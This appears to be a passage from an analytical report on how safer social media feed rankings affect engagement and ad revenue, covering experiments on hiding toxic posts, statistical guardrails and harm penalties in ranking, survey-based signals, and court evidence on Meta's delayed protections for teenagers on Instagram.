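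The evidence on how safer feeds affect engagement and retention is mixed. According to Cunningham, demoting clickbait usually helped retention, while demoting sensitive content often hurt it. In the six-week experiment that hid toxic posts, the loss of engagement stayed about the same from week to week.

A six-week test may be too short to show whether a safer feed reduces engagement permanently. Stray and colleagues believe their six-month experiment captured the lasting effects of the new rankings, because they estimate that users take about three months to adjust. But six months would have been too short for Facebook's notification changes, which needed about a year, and for its quality changes, which Ravi Iyer says took about two years to show a benefit. The losses that did reverse came from reducing bad ads, pointless notifications and misleading headlines, which people get tired of,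 whereas toxic posts seem to keep attracting attention.

The retention argument also assumes that people feel better without toxic posts, and a new study gives some reason to doubt this. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen, non-toxic content had no such effect, so missing posts alone do not explain the result. Symptoms were still elevated in a follow-up survey at 12 weeks.

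The researchers' best explanation for the harm is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding a rude post may cut someone off from a friend or from an argument their community cares about. In line with this, the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where most discussion is among strangers.

This is one fairly small study of desktop users, and it measures only the effect on the reader. People targeted by toxic posts may be much better off if fewer others see them. The study weakens the case that hiding toxic posts will pay for itself through happier users, but I would not conclude that platforms should leave them up.

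### What lost time means for revenue

A 9 percent loss of time would mean a 9 percent loss of advertising revenue only if ad load and ad prices stayed the same. Ad load did not stay the same when the extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, because ads fell by 27 percent.

A minute of use also brings in more revenue from some users than from others. In the experiment that hid ads, ads made up about 13 percent of the items in an average Facebook feed before any were hidden. The standard deviation across users was 4.6 percentage points, so a user one standard deviation above the average saw about twice as many ads per item as a user one below. Stable differences between people accounted for about two-thirds of the day-to-day variation. A safety change that mostly affects users with many ads will therefore reduce revenue more than one would expect from its average effect on time spent.

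A platform could try to recover the lost revenue by showing more ads. The same experiment implies that time falls by no more than about 0.1 percent for each 1 percent increase in ad load. To make up for a 5 percent loss of time, Facebook would have to raise its ad load by about 6 percent, from 13 percent of the feed to 13.8 percent. This assumes that the extra supply would not push down the price of ads. And if showing more ads were profitable, Facebook would have a reason to do it even without the safety change, so it's a little generous to count the extra revenue as compensation.

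Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a safer feed. The price of each remaining ad would have to rise by 37 percent to offset a 27 percent fall in ads. The browser experiments can't show whether prices would rise, because advertisers don't change their bids when a few hundred people install an extension.

In their study of toxic content, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that causal evidence on how advertisers respond to toxicity is lacking, and they suspect that the response is small. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about their ads appearing next to harmful posts. The average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. The researchers call the fall small by historical standards, but 61 percent is a large drop, even though prices recovered quickly. Average prices also leave out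 the revenue lost from advertisers who stopped buying, and much else changed at Twitter in those years. The researchers also cite a study which found that companies are often unaware that their ads appear near misinformation, in which case they are unlikely to pay extra to avoid it.

The advertiser-trust argument remains mostly untested. It is more convincing for a sudden scandal, which advertisers hear about, than for a gradual improvement in the feed, which they may never notice.

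None of the experiments on safer feeds measured revenue directly, and only two produced an estimate. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues multiplied the lost ads on Facebook and Twitter by average 2022 prices ($6.72 and $1.74 per thousand views, respectively) and estimated a loss of $440 across all users during the intervention. For Facebook, the loss was about 1.5 cents per person per day. The estimate assumes prices would stay the same.

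Kalra estimates that giving everyone on the Indian platform a random feed would cost it about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month. Kalra also calculates that users saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts for each rupee lost. The average user in the study saw about five fewer toxic posts, which implies a loss of about 2 rupees per user, or 400 million rupees across 200 million users. That is a hundred times the first estimate. The platform would lose less on less active users, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so neither figure is much use for estimating what a platform would lose.

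| Change | Period measured | Measured time | Measured revenue | Inferred revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden (Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues) | 6 weeks | Facebook −9.2%, YouTube −6.8%, Twitter no clear change | None | −$440 across all users, at 2022 ad prices |
| Random feed in India (Kalra) | First month | −35% | None | −4 million rupees a month if applied to everyone; very uncertain |
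| Chronological feed, 2020 election (Guess and colleagues) | 3 months | Facebook about −20%, Instagram about −10% | None | None |
| Constructive posts promoted or added (Stray and colleagues) | Up to 6 months | Per day: Facebook −22 seconds, Reddit −12 seconds, X +19 seconds | None | None |
| Sleep reminders (Luo and colleagues) | Campaign week | +2.18% in total, +14.75% late at night | None | None |

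## How can ranking reduce harm at the lowest cost in engagement?

The contrast between the random feed in India and the filter for toxic posts suggests that a platform loses the least engagement if it changes the ranking only where the change prevents harm. It can block releases that increase harm, subtract a penalty for harm from each post's score, give more weight to signals of what people value, or limit a change to certain posts and users.

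### Proving that a change does little harm

With a safety guardrail, a platform releases a change only if it raises harm by no more than a set margin. Harm metrics are noisy, so staff need a rule for deciding whether a test has shown this. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the usual rule for changes that should leave the main metrics unaffected. A change passes if the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, includes zero. Applied to harm, this rule allows any change for which the test shows "no significant increase".

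A non-inferiority test is a stronger check. Before the test, staff choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they will accept. The change passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. In the earlier example, where a harm reaches 0.1 percent of users, a margin of a 2 percent relative rise would require the test to rule out an increase to 0.102 percent or more.

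| Users per group | Measured rise in harm | 95% confidence interval | "No significant increase" | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | −8% to +48% | Release | Block |
| 1 million | 5% | −4% to +14% | Release | Block |
| 100 million | 1% | +0.1% to +1.9% | Block | Release |

The first two changes may well increase harm, but they pass the weaker rule because the tests are too small to prove it. In the third test, harm has probably risen slightly, and the weaker rule blocks the change even though the rise appears to be within the margin. Alcain and colleagues point out that this rule is stricter when there is more data. A team could therefore get a risky change released by testing it on too few people.

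Non-inferiority tests need many users. Even a change with no effect on harm would need about 40 million users per group for an 80 percent chance of passing the test above, or 1.6 million with a margin of 10 percent. Alcain and colleagues say practitioners often abandon these tests for this reason and go back to the weaker rule. A wider margin is easier to test but allows more harm, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying the margin to something concrete instead of a round number. On a platform with 100 million users, a 2 percent rise in this harm would affect 2,000 more people.

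Adding more guardrails makes a harmless change even less likely to pass. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's release rule. At least one target metric must improve significantly, every guardrail must pass a non-inferiority test, no metric may get significantly worse, and the experiment itself must pass quality checks. If a harmless change has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. To keep the overall chance at 80 percent, Spotify's method would design each test so that a harmless change has about a 98 percent chance of passing it, which takes roughly twice as many users as an 80 percent chance does.

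Alcain and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of both the size of a possible loss and the noise in the test. The expected loss is the chance that a change does damage multiplied by the average damage if it does. For a rise in harm,

expected loss = s × φ(m/s) + m × Φ(m/s)

where m is the measured rise, s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If a test measures no change in harm, the expected loss is about 0.4s. In the example, that is 1.8 percent with a million users per group and 0.18 percent with 100 million, so a small test makes a change harder to release.

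The researchers checked the measure against an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments. A threshold of 1 percent reproduced all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen that threshold to fit them. When they left out each experiment in turn, the measure matched 16 of the 17. A simpler measure based only on the chance of damage did equally well. The experiments concerned Meta's main metrics, not harm.

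A guardrail works only if people respect it. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for running experiments on a commercial recommender. When a change breaches a guardrail, the system sends it to human review, where it can still be approved if its benefit is large enough. This is sensible when the guardrail measures something minor, but with a safety metric it means that a change that makes the product less safe can go ahead if it raises engagement enough.

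### Putting a price on harm

A guardrail can block a bad change, but it doesn't help staff choose among several acceptable ones. Constrained optimisation does. If E is engagement and H is harm, a platform can either

maximise E, subject to H ≤ h

or

maximise E − λH

In the first version, h is the most harm the platform will allow. In the second, λ (lambda) is the engagement it will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose the platform has three rankings to choose from.

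| Ranking | E | H | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 10 | 99 | 90 | 50 |
| Moderate | 99 | 6 | 98.4 | 93 | 69 |
| Strict | 96 | 5 | 95.5 | 91 | 71 |

Moving from the current ranking to the moderate one loses 1 unit of engagement and avoids 4 units of harm, so each unit of harm avoided loses 0.25 units of engagement. Moving from the moderate ranking to the strict one loses 3 more units of engagement and avoids only 1 more unit of harm. The current ranking is therefore best if λ is below 0.25, the moderate one if λ is between 0.25 and 3, and the strict one if λ is above 3.

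A limit of h = 6 also selects the moderate ranking, and h = 5 selects the strict one. But if harmful posts multiply during an election, a fixed limit forces the platform to give up more engagement, while a fixed λ lets harm rise. A limit can also select compromises that no value of λ would. For example, a ranking with E = 97.2 and H = 5.5 is the best of the four if the limit is 5.5, but at every λ either the moderate or the strict ranking scores higher.

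The platform can subtract the penalty from each post's score. In the earlier example of two posts competing for the top of a feed, post B scored 1.29 and post A scored 0.85. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of harm at 30 percent for B and 2 percent for A. With λ = 1, B still ranks first, with 0.99 to A's 0.83. With λ = 2, A ranks first, with 0.81 to B's 0.69.

Staff may be able to adjust λ without retraining the system. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) shows this for a system that offers users incentives to engage. As λ rose, both the cost of the incentives and revenue fell steadily. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) gives a method for predicting a suitable λ for each user, so that a recommender can meet limits on exposure to different topics without solving a new optimisation problem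 for every feed. Neither system dealt with harmful content.

A penalty for harm can also have no effect at all. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends harmful items, although its users can find them elsewhere. A user clicks on a recommendation with probability p. Otherwise, the user picks something independently, and it is harmful with probability r. The platform then maximises

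p − λ(1 − p)r = p(1 + λr) − λr

If recommendations don't affect r, the best policy is to maximise clicks, whatever λ is. But if people's tastes move towards what they watch, a permitted video that resembles harmful ones can raise r, and the platform has to account for this.

Chee and colleagues simulated this using data on 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. For science fiction, a recommender that allowed for changing tastes got clicks 81 percent of the time and led to harm 3.7 percent of the time. One that treated tastes as fixed did worse on both, at 75 and 5.4 percent. A recommender that re-estimated tastes at intervals, but treated them as fixed each time, did no better than this second one. The researchers assumed how tastes change instead of measuring it.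 They also assumed that the platform filters out every harmful item, which no real platform does.

### Who sets λ, and what if the classifier is wrong?

Experiments can show how much each step reduces engagement, but not how much engagement a company should give up. Alcain and colleagues suggest that a central board set the acceptable loss on each metric, so that the company has to state it. Their proposal concerns small losses in exchange for engineering benefits, but a board could set λ in the same way. It would also need separate values for different harms, since a unit of spam does less harm than a unit of self-harm content. The board would still answer to the company, although some of the harm falls on people who don't use the platform.

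The penalty also depends on how well the platform can identify harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 percent of the harmful posts and 2 percent of the rest. It flags 800 harmful posts and 1,980 harmless ones. So 71 percent of the demoted posts are harmless, and 200 harmful posts keep their full score.

Classifier errors also change how much engagement is lost per unit of harm avoided. If only a fifth of the apparent fall in harm from 10 to 6 were real, the moderate ranking would lose 1.25 units of engagement per unit of harm avoided instead of 0.25, and at λ = 1 it would no longer be worth adopting. Raising λ would not fix this, because it would demote the wrongly flagged posts further and still miss the harmful posts that the classifier had passed.

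### Surveys, quality ratings and controls

Some non-engagement signals reduce harm and also help retain users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on evidence from leaked Facebook documents, company statements and a one-day workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

Quality ratings have the strongest evidence. Facebook kept a holdout of users whose feeds had fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4 percent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. The terms against clickbait and pages full of ads mattered most. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the holdout after three months. As in the earlier cases, these gains came from demoting content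 that people tire of.

Platforms can sometimes infer a post's quality from who engages with it. A Facebook study in 2020 found that comments attracting politically diverse people tended to be more respectful than comments appealing to one side. Using this signal to rank posts is called bridging-based ranking. It doesn't require reviewers to rate every post, but it can miss a harmful post that both sides enjoy.

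Surveys get closer to what people value. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used predicted answers to questions about individual posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook, using predicted answers to "worth your time" in the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent. But the predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explained only about 4 percent of the variation. Wording also matters, because most people give a 4 or 5 out of 5 to a question that sets a low bar.

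More recent work at Meta has produced gains in engagement too. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main system's existing predictions, and its score becomes another input to the value model. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users,

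- high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent;
- low ratings fell by 6.84 percent;
- total engagement rose by 5.2 percent;
- violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 percent.

The safety gain is tiny compared with the others, which is unsurprising because the survey has no questions about harm. Someone with an eating disorder could truthfully answer that a video about extreme dieting matches their interests.

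In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers, about 64,000 from 18 countries, predicted next-day return better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did. In a 14-day test, a ranking that used predicted answers improved retention, engagement and measures of content quality and safety. But the question is designed to measure what brings people back, so a platform that relied on it would still favour any harmful post that people would return for.

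Controls let users state their preferences directly, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop put usage at a few percent or less, except for the button for following accounts. Defaults matter much more. According to a Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. The effect of a control may also wear off. Tapping "Show Less" on a Facebook reel lowers the ranking score of that reel and similar ones only temporarily, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023).

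The small X in the corner of each Facebook post has been more useful, partly because it is always visible. Facebook trained a model on this kind of feedback to predict who would dislike a post. Using the model in ranking cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent. People can abuse such buttons, as they do user reports, so some platforms limit how much each user's feedback counts.

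### Choosing weights that reflect value

A platform can also reduce harm by changing the weights on the engagement signals it already uses. At Facebook, internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation and toxicity. The rule from Milli and colleagues introduced earlier sets each signal's weight in proportion to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its prediction. Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 4, while a "wow" has a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1. The ratios are 0.15 and 0.4, so the wow should get 73 percent of the total weight, even though it is less faithful.

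The researchers tested the rule on data from about 70 million links that people had shared on Facebook. They took the "love" reaction as their standard of value and measured the value-faithfulness of the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They then ranked each month's links from 2017 using weights calculated from the month before, and compared three sets of weights:

- their own rule, which gave the most weight to "love" and "wow";
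- value-faithfulness alone, which gave the most to "love" and "like";
- Facebook's weights at the time, which gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like.

Their rule put links with the highest total value at the top. Its top links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from better-quality websites. The result for value is partly circular, because the researchers used the "love" reaction both to choose the weights and to score the outcome. The results for misinformation and website quality are more convincing, because the researchers used neither to choose the weights.

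Still, the study used past data and ranked links the same way for everyone instead of personalising feeds. Nobody saw the new rankings, so the study can't show how much engagement they would have lost or how publishers would have responded. It also included only links with at least 100,000 views in a month, which had already done well under Facebook's own ranking.

New weights can only reorder the posts that reach the ranking stage. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks feeds by the values that posts express, such as concern for others, but it reorders only posts that have already passed through an engagement-based system. According to the paper, acting at an earlier stage could change the feed more.

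### Changing only some posts or some users' feeds

A change also reduces total engagement less if it affects less of the platform. If political posts account for 5 percent of engagement and a new ranking loses a tenth of that, total engagement falls by only 0.5 percent. Facebook made a change of this kind when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also had special rankings for political and health posts, where several participants had found that engagement and quality conflicted most. However, harmful posts that the topic classifier misses keep their old ranking.

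A platform can be even more selective and hide only the worst posts. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12 percent. In the second, a classifier scored each post and comment soon after it appeared and hid anything that scored 0.7 or more for toxicity. Views of offensive posts fell by 95 percent, with no significant change in visits, posts viewed or ads viewed over 60 days.

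Grüning and Katsaros conclude that filtering may be a low-risk way to make offensive content less visible. Their data on visits support this fairly well, since they rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent. For ads, "no significant change" is weak evidence of no effect, as it is for harm. The published averages and test statistic imply a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of 1.5 percent, so the trial can't rule out a serious loss of revenue.

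The filter also had little to remove, because only about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post. The browser extension that reduced time on Facebook hid far more, because its toxicity threshold was much lower. The platforms differed, but the results are consistent with the λ example, in which the first reduction in harm lowers engagement only slightly and later ones lower it more.

Another option is to target the users most at risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it. However, these users may work around such a change. In Kalra's experiment in India, people with more interest in toxic posts sought them out when the random feed stopped supplying them.

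*First, do no harm* (2026) simulates a recommender that becomes stricter as a user's estimated vulnerability to suicide rises. An ordinary recommender kept harmful content at about 10 percent of its top ten items, while the new one reduced it to zero as the user's crisis deepened and added therapeutic content. The simulation supplied each user's vulnerability, but a real platform would have to infer it from behaviour, so it would miss some people in danger and restrict others who were fine. The platform would also have to check how the added videos affected later recommendations, because the sleep reminders studied by Luo and colleagues kept people up later.

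A platform could set a higher λ for young users. Suppose under-18s account for 10 percent of use and get the strict ranking from the earlier example, while adults get the moderate one. Average engagement is then 98.7, compared with 96 if everyone gets the strict ranking. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Workshop participants thought it possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but much harder to improve young people's general well-being. According to Meta's internal documents from 2022, young users rarely change their settings, so the protection would have to be on by default. The platform also has to know which users are young, because a 13-year-old who registers as 19 would get the adult ranking.

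## Which safety changes were delayed or dropped over expected losses?

Platforms seldom publish the losses they expect from a safety change. Lawsuits and leaks have made some of these estimates public, mostly Meta's for changes meant to protect teenagers on Instagram. In several cases, staff proposed a protection, colleagues forecast a loss of users or revenue, and the company released the protection years later or in a weaker form.

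Platforms estimate the effects of nearly every change, so a forecast loss alone doesn't explain a delay. The evidence is stronger when a document or witness gives the reason for the decision.

### Court filings, documents and testimony

The fullest account is *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (Lieff Cabraser, 2025), a brief that school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube filed in November 2025. Lieff Cabraser is one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The brief combines the lawyers' allegations with extracts from internal documents and sworn pretrial testimony. The documents and testimony are better evidence than the allegations, but the lawyers chose the extracts to support their case. The public version also blacks out many figures, especially TikTok's.

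No court had ruled on the truth of these claims when the districts made them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later declined to rule for the companies without a trial. She did so in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, which concerns one Kentucky school district, and in the same court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which concerns claims by 29 states against Meta. On a motion for summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing it. The rulings therefore mean that a jury could reasonably believe the plaintiffs, but they don't decide whether the allegations are true.

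Four of the states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Their first witness was Arturo Béjar, who worked at Meta as an engineer from 2009 to 2015 and as a safety contractor from 2019 to 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified the following week.

### Private accounts for teenagers

Only followers the owner has approved can see posts on a private Instagram account. From 2019, some staff wanted new teenage accounts to start out private, with limits on who could message, tag or mention the owner. These are the main steps the Lieff Cabraser brief describes, with the kind of evidence it cites for each.

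| Date | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | After interviewing users, a researcher recommended making all teenage accounts private by default | Document, testimony |
| Spring 2020 | The growth team forecast a loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Testimony |
| April 2020 | Researchers learned that Instagram would not create the new defaults | Document, testimony |
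| August 2020 | Five teams recommended launching; the growth team recommended against it | Document, testimony |
| March 2021 | Meta announced limits on messages from adults to teenagers who don't follow them | Public statement |
| 2021 | New users under 16 began to see the private option already selected at sign-up | Testimony |
| Late 2024 | Meta made all teenage accounts private by default | Testimony |

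The growth team objected in August 2020 that the change would leave Instagram with 2.2 percent fewer daily teenage users after five years. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier one of 1.5 million, which counts monthly users. Both are forecasts, but the reasoning behind them is plausible, because a newcomer whose posts few people can see will make fewer connections and have less reason to return.

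Meta estimated in another internal document that the private default would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Over a year, that is about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for each monthly teenage user lost. In the earlier formula for trading engagement against harm, rejecting the change implied a λ of less than 1/1,300 of a user per unwanted interaction. This calculation is rough because the estimates of users lost and interactions prevented may assume different versions of the change.

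The districts' lawyers multiply the same 5.4 million by 365 and allege that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. They are too confident, because they treat a forecast as a daily count and assume that the rate stayed constant. They also describe all the interactions as between adults and minors, although the estimate was for unwanted interactions in general. The weaker version that Meta released in 2021 would not have prevented all of them either.

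There is good evidence that the expected loss was the main reason for the 2020 decision. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all supported a launch, and only the growth team opposed it. In later documents, employees wrote that "the growth impact was too high" and that the company had dropped the idea because of growth concerns.

Researchers gave another reason in an internal note from April 2020, arguing that new users form positive connections with people they don't know. The lawyers allege that managers had already decided and asked the researchers to justify the decision. They quote a request in one document for "a story that frames our decision". Whatever the motive, the argument is still reasonable, because a private account also keeps out strangers who share a hobby.

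Some staff doubted that the change would make anyone safer. One employee wrote that it had a terrible effect on teenage engagement and "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", Meta's term for safety metrics. But those metrics may have measured the wrong thing. The Washington Post's *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram, employees raised safety* reports that Béjar's team argued in 2020 that counting views of rule-breaking posts missed many bad experiences. A survey that Béjar later took to Mosseri found that 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous week.

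The 2021 release was a compromise that had new users under 16 choose between a public and a private account, with the private option already selected. Meta told The Washington Post that 8 in 10 young people kept the private setting in tests. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that the company knew this design would produce fewer private accounts than a true default and chose it because of concerns about growth. The change also left out teenagers who already had accounts.

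The separate limits on messages had gaps too. In February 2022, staff found that half of the message requests reaching teenagers still came from adults, partly because the block didn't cover accounts whose age Meta couldn't predict. This was a failure of execution that the brief does not link to a forecast loss. There is also less public evidence about why existing teenage accounts had to wait until 2024 than about the 2020 decision.

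### Hidden like counts

In 2019, Instagram began testing Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users see the count on their own. It was meant to make teenagers less anxious about how their posts compared with others'. According to internal documents, it would also show that the company "cares about wellbeing".

The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the project from documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. It gives the test results with their margins of error. Facebook ran the test only in Australia.

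| Measure | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |

The usually quoted 1 percent revenue loss on Instagram is the middle of a range from 0.1 to 1.9 percent. Instagram showed almost as many ads as before, but people clicked on fewer of them. Time spent fell by only 0.29 percent, according to the Lieff Cabraser brief, so an estimate based on time alone would have missed most of the lost revenue. On Facebook, the test was too imprecise to tell whether revenue had changed.

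Teenagers on both Instagram and Facebook thought the change was good for them and for others, and it made likes less important to Instagram users. It also made popular posts harder to find, which some users disliked. The research team tentatively recommended releasing it on Instagram but admitted that the findings didn't strongly support this, calling the decision "a judgment call". One of its main arguments was that policymakers, the press and academics had responded warmly. The team advised against releasing it on Facebook, where older users cared little about likes and teenagers made up only about 5 percent of users.

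Instagram planned to release a feature that hid like counts on March 3, 2020, but didn't. A later document gave the options of launching it after more research and adjustments or blocking the launch because the feature failed to meet commercial targets, including revenue. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but was unconvinced that a full release would be positive. Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. The company said that hiding the counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

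Making the feature optional removed nearly all of the expected loss. If revenue falls in proportion to the number of people using the setting, Instagram would lose about 0.007 percent of its revenue at the 0.72 percent adoption rate mentioned earlier. Making it optional also removed most of the benefit, since only 3.48 percent of young users turned on the setting between January 2023 and March 2025.

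Expected losses were one of several reasons Instagram did not hide like counts by default. In the documents, one employee called hiding likes one of the clearest things Instagram could do for well-being, while the research team had been much more cautious about the evidence. Some users also had a sensible objection to the change, but a company worried only about annoying them could have hidden the counts by default and let people turn them back on.

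### Take a Break

In 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, a feature that prompts users to pause after a set time in the app. According to the Lieff Cabraser brief, staff knew it would work best if it was on by default, because few people look for such tools in the settings. But the team was not allowed even to test that version on new teenage users.

A former employee testified that managers saw a default as a "one-way door" because withdrawing a safety feature after release would look bad, so Instagram would have to accept any loss. Staff were also instructed in a planning document to disregard versions that materially damaged the company's main metrics, including time spent and revenue. Instagram released the optional version, which it expected to have no effect on those metrics.

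There is no public estimate of what the default would have lost, and Meta could not have measured the loss without a test. Fear of an irreversible loss seems to have been enough to stop it from running one. That was a poor reason, since a small test would have shown whether the fear was justified.

Several very different adoption figures have circulated, partly because they measure different things.

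| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 99% | Internal forecast of the share of teenagers who would not use the feature |
| 0.45% | Adoption rate cited in the school districts' brief |
| 1.8% | Share of teenagers using it at one point, from a document shown at the Oakland trial |
| More than 90% | Share who kept the reminder on, among teenagers who had already set it |

The 0.45 and 1.8 percent figures may come from different dates or groups of users, but both are very low. They are also consistent with the 90 percent figure Instagram published when it launched the feature. If 18 in 1,000 teenagers turned on the reminder and 90 percent of them kept it on, about 16 would still have it. A parent who read only that 90 percent of teenagers kept the reminder on could easily have thought it was popular.

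Mosseri confirmed under oath that Meta had never disclosed the low share and that parents could not have known it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta in child safety* (2026). He said the reminders had helped, "but not nearly as much as we hoped". Meta turned them on for all teenage accounts in late 2024, which he said made the early figures "entirely moot". The lawyer for the states pointed out that they had sued Meta the year before.

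Béjar was harsher, calling the feature "designed to fail" and comparing it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on for every trip (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He also testified that pay and performance reviews for people working on the product depended mostly on how many people used it and for how long, which made safety "an afterthought". If so, a manager might turn down a safety change without any order from above because it would make the team's results look worse.

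The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture* reports that Meta's lawyer asked Béjar during cross-examination whether he or his teams had solved any of the harms in question. That is a fair challenge to the idea that Meta had complete solutions ready and refused to use them. It is less relevant to Take a Break, because Meta had already built the tool and only had to choose the default. Béjar's first-hand knowledge ends in 2021, so he cannot explain from experience why Meta changed the default three years later.

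In 2017, safety staff proposed ways to silence notifications at night or during school. Instagram did not release Quiet Mode, an optional setting, until 2023, and only 0.26 percent of users turned it on. A former employee who helped develop it testified that worries about growth and usage had led to a less protective version.

### Filters and recommendations

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended a permanent ban. Zuckerberg lifted the temporary ban in May 2020 but told staff not to promote the filters in Instagram's gallery. A document on the decision lists growth and competition among the key considerations, because people who wanted the filters might go elsewhere. The document doesn't forecast a loss, and the extract doesn't show how much weight Zuckerberg gave this concern.

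Some rejected proposals would have changed the recommender itself. A researcher who suggested a chronological feed testified that colleagues laughed at the idea and said it would lower engagement. A chronological feed did lower engagement in the 2020 election experiment, but its effects on harmful content were mixed, so it is unclear whether the proposal would have made the feed safer overall.

Another team built a classifier to find posts likely to make people feel worse about their appearance, so that Instagram could stop recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project. The lawyers cite this as another case of putting growth before safety, but the testimony they quote does not include Mosseri's reason.

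Jayakumar testified to two reasons why Instagram was slow to deal with posts that are harmless individually but harmful in large numbers, such as a page full of dieting tips. A significant reason was the difficulty of making any safety change that might noticeably reduce growth or daily use. The other was that too few people worked on the problem. The two may be related, since a company decides how many people to hire for safety work, but more staff would not have removed the objection about growth.

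The brief also describes a Meta guardrail under which a ranking change could worsen safety by up to 0.24 percent for teenagers but only 0.1 percent for users in general. The lawyers find this shocking, and Meta's expert agreed that it could plausibly give teenagers less protection than they should have.

The margin for teenagers may be wider for a statistical reason. Any test includes fewer teenagers than users overall, and a margin 2.4 times as wide needs only about a sixth as many people for the same reliability. The effect could still be serious. If 20 successive releases each increased harm by the full margin, harm would rise by 4.9 percent for teenagers and 2 percent for users overall. A longer test would have allowed a tighter margin for teenagers but delayed each release.

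### Meta's answer

Meta says that plaintiffs' lawyers have built a misleading story from "cherry-picked quotes" and that the full record shows it putting teenagers' safety first. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists protections released since 2017, including suicide prevention tools, limits on messages from adults, and controls that let parents cap their children's time. Meta says some of these protections, such as private accounts for all teenagers, may hurt its profits.

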